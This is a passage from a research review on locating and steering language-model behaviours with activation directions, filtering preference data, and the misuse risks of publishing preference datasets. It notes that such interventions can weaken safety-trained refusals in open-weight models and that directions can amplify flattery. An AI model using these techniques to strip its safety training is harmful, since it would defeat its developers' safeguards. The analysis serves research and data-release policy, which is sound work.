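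The experiment covers only one model and one behaviour. Location still matters for editing, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not match full training. The edits are also not fully local, because the method as described restricts $b$ to the chosen heads but not $a$, so the strength of an edit at one head can depend on all 32 heads in its layer. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers, so they may affect how the model ranks given answers more than what it writes.

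### Swapping activations between a base and a tuned model

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, argues that preference training itself acts mainly in a few middle layers. The study uses 80 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, the base model and the tuned Instruct model. Chaudhury ran the same text through both, replaced one layer's activations in the base model with those from the tuned model, and measured the change in

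$$\log p(\text{chosen}) - \log p(\text{rejected})$$

Swaps in the middle layers raised this gap most, with the effect concentrated at layer 8 of 16. Swaps in early and late layers had little effect. Replacing activations with noise, or swapping them from the base model into the tuned one, changed the average gap very little.

Comparing every layer is better than reporting one successful edit. But each layer receives only the tuned model's own activations at that layer, which may not be the best edit there. Wang and Veitch's heads also differed sharply under a fixed recipe, but the difference largely vanished with optimised edits. Chaudhury did not optimise edits at other layers, so the difference between layers could also largely vanish with optimised edits.

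A swap at layer 8 also transfers more than layer 8's own output, because the residual stream contains everything that the tuned model's earlier layers added. Replacing the whole stream after the last layer should therefore give the base model nearly the same predictions as the tuned model, so the small effects in late layers are puzzling. The swap may have covered only part of the stream. Or the tuned model may favour the chosen answers only slightly more than the base model does on these pairs, in which case the peak in the middle layers may be a side effect of mixing two models.

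The supporting analysis is weak too. Chaudhury used LASSO, a regression method that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, to predict each pair's gain from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, but it was −0.18, so larger distances at that layer went with smaller gains. Distances at neighbouring layers tend to be strongly correlated, and with 80 pairs LASSO may select one almost by chance.

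It is also unclear how much of the difference between the models comes from preference training. The paper says in one passage that the tuned model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, and in another that it was trained with DPO. As Chaudhury acknowledges, the experiment covers only one pair of models, so it is at most a reason to test the middle layers of others. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* had earlier found that deactivated neurons explain under a third of DPO's effect on toxicity, which suggests that preference training acts on several parts of a model at once.

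### Layers that read well and layers that steer well

The probe in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* generalised best at layer 32, but steering Gemma 3 27B's choice between two tasks worked mainly at layers 17 to 26 and hardly at all above layer 35. One possible reason, illustrated by the invented 32-layer model, is that the choice may be settled before layer 32. The probe also read the token that ends the user's turn, while the steering acted on the words describing the tasks. Steering those words has little effect once the information in them has passed to later tokens.

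The same paper tested whether one direction works across personas. A probe trained on the default assistant's choices predicted those of six prompted personas better than assuming that they shared the assistant's preferences. Steering along the probe's direction moved the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95%, averaged over the six. Probes trained separately for each persona had an average cosine of only 0.09 with one another, but because probe weights are filters, this is poor evidence that the personas use different representations. However, in another model, Qwen 3.5 122B, probes hardly transferred between the default assistant and a persona trained into the weights.

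*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of layer for emotions in three models that handle text, sound and images.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

The best steering layers all lie between 48% and 74% of the way up the network, while the best reading layers are scattered. The paper reports that steering Qwen towards joy was about 26 times as effective in the middle layers as at the best reading layer, but this compares steering at four layers with steering at one. When only one layer was steered in each case, the ratio was about 7. At the best reading layer, the joy direction worked no better than a random vector.

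Probe accuracy is still a useful guide in some cases. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), which studies speech models, found a correlation of 0.64 between probe accuracy and steering benefit across layers in one setting, with the two peaks only one layer apart, but no correlation in another. The number of edited layers also matters. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at one well-chosen layer faded within a few layers, but steering over a range of layers affected the output.

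Even within one layer, the best direction for reading can differ from the best direction for steering. Sadeghi and Becker repeated their comparison at ten depths in three models, for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best reading direction was.

### A known location that resists editing

A layer can also take part in the computation and still be hard to steer. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied mathematical solutions that are correct except for one wrong plus or minus sign. At each layer, they converted the model's activation into token scores and measured how much higher the written sign scored than the alternative. Across five models and two kinds of problem, this difference peaked in the last quarter of the network for 70–100% of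 the errors.

Subtracting a direction for the minus sign changed the sign in 13 of 14 new integration problems where Llama 3.3 70B had wrongly written a minus. In Phi-4, the same edit changed almost none, although the location was at least as clear as in Llama. Phi-4 writes the sign redundantly over about 15 layers, and the written sign has a much larger lead, so one edit cannot easily overturn it.

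The subtraction also turned correct minus signs into errors, but it left all 72 correct plus signs in Llama unchanged. The direction therefore controls which sign the model writes, regardless of whether that sign is right.

### Directions that work in reverse

Some directions detect a behaviour well but suppress it when added to a model's activations. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports such directions in individual attention heads of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. For one head in Qwen, the direction was the difference between its mean activations on texts that favoured wealth-seeking and on texts that didn't. In 97% of random pairs with one text of each kind, the text that favoured wealth-seeking scored higher along this direction. But adding more of the direction made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often.

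A head that corrects for a behaviour would produce this pattern. Let $f$ be a flattery signal from one part of the model. A head detects the signal and writes $h = f$, and later layers set the answer's flattery to

$$t = f - 0.5h$$

Without an edit, $t = 0.5f$, so a high $h$ goes with a flattering answer. But adding 1 to $h$ lowers $t$ by 0.5. Similarly, the presence of fire engines predicts a fire, but sending more does not make the fire larger.

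This is consistent with Belrose's theorem, which concerns the mean difference of the whole activation. Adding (1, 1) to $(f, h)$ raises $t$ by 0.5, as the theorem requires. Steering a single head adds only (0, 1), which the theorem does not cover. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar opposing effect in Qwen 2.5 72B, where one late layer counteracts others that always promote a minus sign.

Torop and colleagues can often detect an inverted direction before the model writes anything. They add the direction at several strengths and check whether the readings in later heads that detect the concept rise or fall. This test correctly classified 81% of 90 directions, half of which were inverted. Reversing the suspect directions in ITI improved its results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen.

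The 45 inverted directions do not show how common inversion is, because Torop and colleagues picked the three strongest cases for each combination of model and concept. But the improvement in ITI suggests that inverted heads are common enough to matter when a method selects heads by how well they detect a behaviour.

### Locating a behaviour in the data

Directions can also help locate a behaviour's source in the training data. If $u$ is a unit vector for a behaviour, taken from a separate contrast set, the dataset's mean difference along $u$ is exactly the average of the scores of individual pairs:

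$$d\cdot u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\cdot u$$

In both poem pairs, the chosen answer was plain, and the unit vector from flattering to plain is (−0.6, −0.8). The pairs score 5.8 and 4.2 along this vector. A third pair with a difference of (2, 3), perhaps from a labeller who preferred the flattering answer, would score −3.6.

These scores help predict what preference training will do, as expected from the link between the mean difference and the first training step. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026), Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted how DPO would change a model's values, using the dot products between pairs' activation differences and directions for various values. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. *Predictive data debugging* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an $R^2$ of 0.9 for predicting which behaviours a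 preference dataset will strengthen or weaken.

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *LEGEND*, use the scores to grade pairs. An ordinary label records which answer is safer but not by how much. LEGEND computes a mean-difference direction for safety, scores each pair along it, and sorts the scores into ten equally full bins with margins $m$ from 0.1 to 1. The reward model then trains on

$$-\log\sigma(r^{+} - r^{-} - m)$$

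where $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ are the rewards for the chosen and rejected answers. A larger margin requires a larger gap between them.

On two safety datasets, the margins raised the accuracy of four reward models by about two percentage points on average. The test sets contained 662 and 1,000 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points, but every model improved on both. Margins from three extra reward models gave similar gains but took three to twelve times as long to produce. Using the raw activation difference without the projection lowered accuracy in most cases. When Feng and colleagues scored with a 13-billion-parameter model instead of the usual 7-billion one, two of the four reward models did worse than with no margins.

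LEGEND keeps mislabelled pairs. With three bins, the poem pairs would get margins of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so training would still favour the gushing answer in the third pair, but less strongly.

A negative score does not prove that a label is wrong. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and a direction identifies the better answer 75% of the time. Only 25% of the pairs with negative scores would then be mislabelled, and the rest would be correctly labelled pairs that the direction misjudged. Many of these may be close calls. Galatolo and Beloucif found that their probe's errors on HH-RLHF were concentrated among answers of similar length, where they judged the preference most subjective. Keeping only the pairs on which the probe was confident barely improved the labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) found the same limit in a training method that gives less weight to doubtful pairs. With 20% of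 the labels deliberately swapped, the method gave the swapped pairs 16.9% less weight on average, but most pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth still had correct labels.

### Testing the scores by retraining

Researchers can test whether high-scoring pairs cause a behaviour by removing them and training again. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied an unwanted behaviour that appeared in OLMo 2 7B during DPO. They computed a direction from answers written before and after DPO, and ranked all 378,000 training pairs by their cosine with it. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. Ranking the pairs with a language model or a gradient-based method gave a smaller reduction at about ten times the cost, although both methods did better when the fewest pairs were removed.

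Swapping the labels on the same 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 78%. Xiao and Aranguri see this as a sign that many were mislabelled, but swapping would probably reduce the behaviour more than removal even if every label were right. Swapping a pair's answers reverses its contribution to the mean difference, which is twice as large a change as removing the pair. The top-ranked pairs are better evidence of mislabelling, because in many of them the answer labelled as preferred is the one a careful labeller would reject.

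Rosser and Lee report less encouraging results in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026). They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 example answers. For each of seven behaviours, they then removed the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible and trained again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing random examples, whether they ranked the examples with probes, gradients or a language model. The main exception was declining requests. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples told users that their feelings were valid, yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say so less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training text also did not reduce the share of answers with bold type.

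Filtering works when a distinct group of examples teaches the behaviour, so the scoring methods were not the main problem. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of bad financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and the model trained on this mix misbehaved in 18.7% of its answers to unrelated questions. Removing the half of the data that a probe ranked highest cut this to 2.7%, while removing a random half cut it to 13.9%. But most of the seven behaviours also appeared after training on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out.

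Preference pairs may be easier to filter than single answers, because habits that both answers share cancel out. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) instead filtered ordinary fine-tuning data, using predictions of which examples would cause misbehaviour. This often helped, but in at least one comparison it was not clearly better than no filtering. Removing a random half of the data in that comparison made the model worse, so a fair test of filtering should also compare it with randomly removing the same amount of data.

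## What this means for releasing preference data

A decision about publishing preference pairs should account for the added risk, often called marginal risk, which is the gap between what people can do with the data and what they could do with the best substitute. For example, if someone downloads pairs about flattery and computes a flattery direction, the release has added risk only to the extent that they could not have done as well without it.

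### What a dataset adds

Published preference pairs help someone steer a model only if three conditions hold. The person must be able to read and change the model's activations, which they can do if the developer has published the weights but not if they can only use the model through a website. The model must already represent the behaviour, because a direction can only strengthen or weaken something that later layers respond to. The pairs must also isolate the behaviour, because adding more pairs does not remove a confound.

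These conditions sometimes hold. Xenos and colleagues note that researchers have shown that interventions of this kind can weaken safety-trained refusals in open-weight models. How much a particular dataset adds to that risk depends on how easily people could replace it.

For many behaviours, people without the preference data could easily replace it. Anyone with an open-weight model can already give the model a written instruction, which usually works better than a mean difference, or have a language model write suitable pairs. Suppose the ratio $T/S$ from the sampling formula is 10 for pairs written to differ only in flattery and 100 for ordinary preference pairs. Then 43 of the flattery pairs give as precise a direction as 426 ordinary ones.

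Published data also saves its users money, but much more for training than for steering. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, gives the size of HH-RLHF as about 160,000 pairs. At a dollar per human label, the low end of Lambert's range, labelling that many would cost $160,000. Labelling 426 pairs for steering would cost $426, or less than five dollars if a model did it. A misuser therefore needs less data for steering than for training, but can also do without any one dataset more easily.

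The creators of safety datasets mostly worry that others will use the data to train harmful models. In 2022 Anthropic published conversations in which paid participants tried to make an AI assistant misbehave, a practice called red teaming. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) warn in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that people could use these conversations to train models that give more harmful answers. They say this is fairly easy with public data, citing GPT-4chan, a model that an independent researcher had trained that year on posts from a notoriously toxic message board. GPT-4chan also shows that someone determined to train a harmful model doesn't need a curated dataset.

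### When a dataset is hard to replace

A language model can write both sides of a preference pair about generic behaviours such as flattery, formality and length. Eldagla and colleagues published a synthetic dataset of such pairs, and anyone with a model similar to theirs could produce much the same data. Their model wrote 1,200 responses to 60 prompts, with a high and a low version for each of ten concepts, and a formula turned these into 14,400 preference pairs for 60 invented users.

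Even a dataset on sensitive subjects may consist largely of replaceable text. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public safety dataset from Peking University with 166,800 preference comparisons. Language models wrote all of the answers and at least 77.6% of the prompts. People worked mainly on the labels. With help from AI, 28 full-time workers sorted answers into 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, and compared them for helpfulness and harmlessness.

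Labels on sensitive subjects may also come from people without expertise. Some of the red-teaming conversations concerned subjects such as chemistry, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that the participants who rated them knew enough to judge the answers. Ratings like these record what looked harmful to a layperson, and a language model could probably produce similar ones.

Labels from specialists are harder to replace. Suppose conservators compare pairs of answers about removing old varnish from oil paintings. A language model can write two plausible answers without knowing which method would damage the paint, so nobody could easily reconstruct the labels. But a direction may capture little of this expertise. If the model doesn't represent the difference between safe and damaging methods, the mean difference will reflect whatever else distinguishes the answers, such as detail or caution.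 People could still learn the right method by reading the answers, and a model could learn it by training on them. The decision to publish rare expert knowledge should therefore depend mainly on what the text contains, and little on evidence about steering.

The hardest case to judge is a model that has learned the distinction but doesn't apply it when asked. Expert labels might then yield a direction that model-written pairs would miss. A developer can test for this before publishing by computing one direction from the dataset and another from model-written pairs, then comparing how well each steers an open-weight model. It is also useful to compare both with a written instruction. If the dataset's direction steers no better than the alternatives, publishing the data adds little for steering, though it may carry other risks.

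### What partial release protects

A developer who is unsure about releasing a dataset can publish part of it, or something derived from it. Using flattery as the example behaviour, the table lists what someone would still need to compute a direction and what other researchers would lose.

| Published | Still needed for a flattery direction | Main loss to other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs without labels | A few hundred labels | Checks on the labellers |
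| A small random subset | Nothing | Enough data for training |
| Prompts only | Answers and labels | Any view of how the answers differ |
| A reward model | Answers for it to score | The evidence behind its scores |
| A direction | Nothing, for the same model | Almost everything else |
| All the data, on request | Approval, or someone else's copy | Time and, for some, access |

Hiding the labels doesn't stop a user from finding the direction if chosen and rejected answers remain in separate columns. Swapping the columns only reverses the direction, so the user has two signs to try. Shuffling the answers within each pair removes the average difference, but anyone can read the answers and relabel them. A reader who misjudges flattery 5% of the time needs only about 1.2 times as many pairs as someone with perfect labels.

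Shuffling better protects a general judgement of quality, which is harder to reconstruct. Eldagla and colleagues found that a public reward model agreed with the human labels on 64% of pairs in Community Alignment and 59% in PRISM. If its errors were random, someone using it in place of the human labels would need about 13 times as many pairs for the first dataset and 31 times as many for the second. Its errors are probably not random, so the direction would also lean towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Hiding the labels therefore gives the least protection for behaviours that are easy to name, which are also the ones people are most likely to want to steer.

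Releasing a small random subset protects even less. With a $T/S$ of 100, cutting a dataset from 10,000 pairs to 1,000 lowers the direction's cosine with the true difference from 0.995 to only 0.95. The cut harms training more, since DPO overtook steering on MT-Bench only when it had far more than a few hundred pairs. A subset therefore hinders people who want to train a safer model more than people who want a direction. Removing pairs by subject is more effective because it can remove all the specialist content.

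Publishing only the prompts protects the varnish dataset well, because the expertise is in the answers. It does little to protect a flattery dataset, because a model can generate the answers. It also prevents anyone from checking whether the chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones, or whether two labellers would have agreed on which to choose.

Releasing a reward model instead of the preference data keeps the text private but lets anyone label new pairs. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic did the reverse, publishing red-teaming conversations with automatic harmlessness scores but withholding the classifier that produced the scores. Withholding the classifier is only a partial barrier, since other researchers can train an approximate copy on the scores. The paper lists building safety classifiers among the good uses of the data.

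Publishing only the direction lets people misuse it without further work, while leaving auditors almost nothing to examine. This may seem cautious because the direction is just a few thousand numbers and contains no offensive text, but auditors cannot tell from it how long the answers were, who labelled them or which subjects they covered.

A direction also doesn't necessarily stay confined to the model it came from. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models give identical output scores for every input, then under mild conditions their final-layer activations are related by

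$$h' = Mh + b$$

where $M$ is an invertible matrix and $b$ a fixed shift. The shift cancels in a mean difference, so a direction $d$ becomes $Md$, the conversion described earlier. Real models do not give identical outputs, but a weaker version of the theorem covers approximate agreement. In experiments, Lee and Kondor carried probes that detect unsafe content from a Qwen model to a Mistral model without any labels for the latter. Those probes only read activations, and the theorem covers only the last layer, so this is indirect evidence about steering. Sadeghi and Becker's converted mean differences, which kept part of their steering effect, are more direct evidence.

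Gating, or giving access only on request, keeps the dataset whole. NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepts it only as an exceptional measure when it is necessary for the public good, as with sensitive medical data. The procedure must be open to a large section of the public, give quick access and remain in place for many years, so it would exclude few people. It would mainly record who has the data and make them accept the terms. It depends on honest applications and can't stop an approved user from passing on a copy. Gating is hardly worth the trouble for flattery pairs, but even a modest obstacle may matter for specialist content, which has no good substitute.

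### The case for openness

Open data lets outsiders find mistakes that its creators missed. When Eldagla and colleagues reran the public code for LoRe, they found the stray brackets around the rejected answers and a second error. The code was meant to use the pretrained reward model's scoring weights as a reference, but it discarded them when loading the model and used a column from an unrelated internal matrix instead. They also found that 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns had no rejected answer. LoRe's creators indicated in correspondence that the formatting error had affected their published accuracies. These checks required both the public code and the public preference data, because the code alone would not have shown how far accuracy fell once both answers had the same format.

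Confounds in the labels are just as hard to find without the text. Movva and colleagues were able to show that LMArena's users tend to vote against refusals because they had both the answers and the votes. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to study how much discretion annotators have when they choose the better answer. Such audits matter to everyone who trains on the data, because a flaw in a widely used dataset can spread to many models. It's hard to know in advance who will find the flaw, which is a good reason not to restrict access to a few approved laboratories.

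Defenders also need preference data. Ji and colleagues used their labels to train a moderation model, which filters harmful requests and answers. It correctly classified 93% of examples as safe or unsafe, compared with 88% for Meta's Llama Guard 2, and wrongly flagged 7.7% of safe examples, compared with Llama Guard 2's 10.7%. The test probably favoured their model, because its training labels used the same definitions as the test. They also trained three language models on the separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels. In comparisons with the original models, the trained versions won 86.5–94.0% of the time on harmlessness and 87.3–87.8% on helpfulness.

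Steering has defensive uses as well. Xenos and colleagues cite work in which steering made models refuse more selectively and better resist attempts to bypass their safety training. Developers can also use directions to screen preference data for unwanted behaviours before training on it.

The cost of collecting data is another argument for sharing it. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that they paid participants at least $60,000, and that the full cost, including engineers and computing, was at least ten times that. Few universities could spend that much. Someone who wants a single direction needs only a few hundred pairs, so a published dataset saves them comparatively little. For generic behaviours, publication therefore helps defenders and auditors more than misusers.

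The argument is weaker for rare expert content. People who want to misuse the data gain more from such content, and few enough developers would use it for defence that each could apply for access. Restricting access would hinder auditing here too, but a developer could reduce the loss by approving outside auditors quickly.

### Terms and access in practice

Anthropic's 2022 decision on whether to release its red-teaming data is well documented. In favour of release, Ganguli and colleagues listed the cost of collecting the data, its use in building safety classifiers, and the value of a norm of sharing what red teaming finds. An earlier public dataset of attacks on chatbots was a precedent, but theirs was about ten times larger and covered more capable models. That made it more useful to everyone, including people who would misuse it, so the precedent didn't justify release by itself. Against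 release, they listed use of the data to train harmful models, bad publicity, distress to readers, leaked personal information and the exposure of weaknesses in deployed systems.

They consulted academic experts and representatives of three companies, who generally favoured release. Even so, they wrote that they had decided "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum for discussing the release. Before publishing, they removed every conversation in which an automatic filter had detected possible personal information.

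Their datasheet, a standard form that describes a dataset, states that the data is for research, especially research that makes models less harmful, and that nobody should use it to train more harmful ones. The conversations are in the same public repository as HH-RLHF, which has an MIT licence according to *Suan*. That licence allows almost any use as long as users keep the copyright notice, so a statement of intended use for HH-RLHF is not legally binding.

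PKU-SafeRLHF has a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use (CC BY-NC 4.0). Ji and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the dataset to train a harmful assistant, and they condemn any such use. But the licence's commercial restriction applies regardless of whether a use is harmful. A company may need separate permission to build a safety filter, while a hobbyist could train a harmful assistant without breaking that restriction.

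Some newer safety datasets have terms aimed at misuse. *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026) introduces a set of Chinese safety prompts, which researchers can request through a form. They must agree to use the prompts only for research and not to fine-tune models for greater harmful capability. The creators publish their full annotation guidelines but withhold every prompt that asks for specific harmful procedures. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of prompts in Kazakh, also requires a form, in which applicants briefly describe their intended use. Its policy forbids training models to produce harmful content, trying the prompts on live systems without permission, and targeting real people.

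Both datasets exist to test models, so their prompts are the sensitive part. Publishing only the prompts would therefore not have been a safeguard. Withholding the procedural prompts is probably the strongest protection either dataset has, because it doesn't depend on applicants keeping their word.

### The conference checklist

Authors submitting papers to NeurIPS state on a checklist whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models "that have a high risk for misuse". They can answer yes, no or not applicable, and "not applicable" means that the paper poses no such risk.

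Eldagla and colleagues released both synthetic preference data and directions but answered "not applicable", explaining that the release included no language model, image generator or scraped data. The answer seems right for their dataset, which a language model could easily rewrite. But their reason concerns the format of the release, not its content, so it would apply equally to expert-written pairs on a dangerous subject.

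Other papers give the same answer. *Towards Spec Learning*, which turns preference pairs into written instructions, anticipates no high risk of misuse. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) releases paired prompts and tools for interpreting existing models, and says none of them is high-risk. But *AuditRepairBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for systems that repair AI agents, answers "yes". It lists an open "Lite" subset, controlled access to the full records when needed, and limits on redistributing the outputs of proprietary models, though it also says its release is not a high-risk generative model. Four papers are too few for a survey, but they show that authors interpret the question differently.

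The wording of the guidance may contribute to this. It covers released models in some detail, but its only specific advice on datasets concerns unsafe images scraped from the internet. Similarly, the NeurIPS code of ethics requires safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse or dual use, but for data it relies mainly on documentation and on licences that state intended uses and limits. A preference dataset about a sensitive behaviour could satisfy both the guidance and the code without anyone asking whether it adds to what people can already do.

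A newer rule addresses part of the problem. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submitted to that track must include a machine-readable description of its limitations, biases and intended uses. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines add a field for social impact, which covers the risk of misuse and any steps taken against it. Missing answers can lead to rejection. Synthetic datasets must meet the same requirements.

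### Documentation that would help

The required fields are broad, and authors could complete them without reporting the figures that matter most for preference pairs. Length is the easiest to add. A developer can report how often the longer answer won and the average length of chosen and rejected answers, both for the whole dataset and for each subject. The same breakdown would help for refusals, headings, lists and other formatting. Where labels are themselves answers, as with yes-or-no questions, reporting the share of chosen responses that gave each answer would reveal the confound that Yuan and Vlachos found.

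Label agreement should also be reported by subject. NeurIPS requests agreement scores where they are available, but one overall score can hide subjects on which labellers hardly agree. Having several people label the same few hundred pairs would be enough for a rough estimate. Users could then work out how many pairs they need and whether labellers disagree because of carelessness or different tastes.

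The description should also name the models that wrote the answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* describes HH-RLHF's answers as coming from an undisclosed language model, which makes it harder to separate what labellers liked from that model's habits. If different models wrote the chosen and rejected answers, users need to know that before they compute any average.

A statement of intended use is more helpful when the developer lists the tests that support it. "Suitable for training reward models on English conversation" is more informative than "for research purposes", especially if the developer adds that nobody has tested the pairs for steering. The licence should match the statement, or the developer should explain that the statement is only a request.

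A column recording why each answer won is dual-use. A developer could use it to select the pairs in which flattery decided the label, then build a cleaner direction for reducing flattery or, just as easily, for increasing it. For flattery, the benefit is clearly worth the risk, since a language model could add the column anyway. When experts label content on a dangerous subject, their reasons may be more sensitive than the labels. A developer could restrict access to those reasons while publishing the totals for length, subject and agreement.
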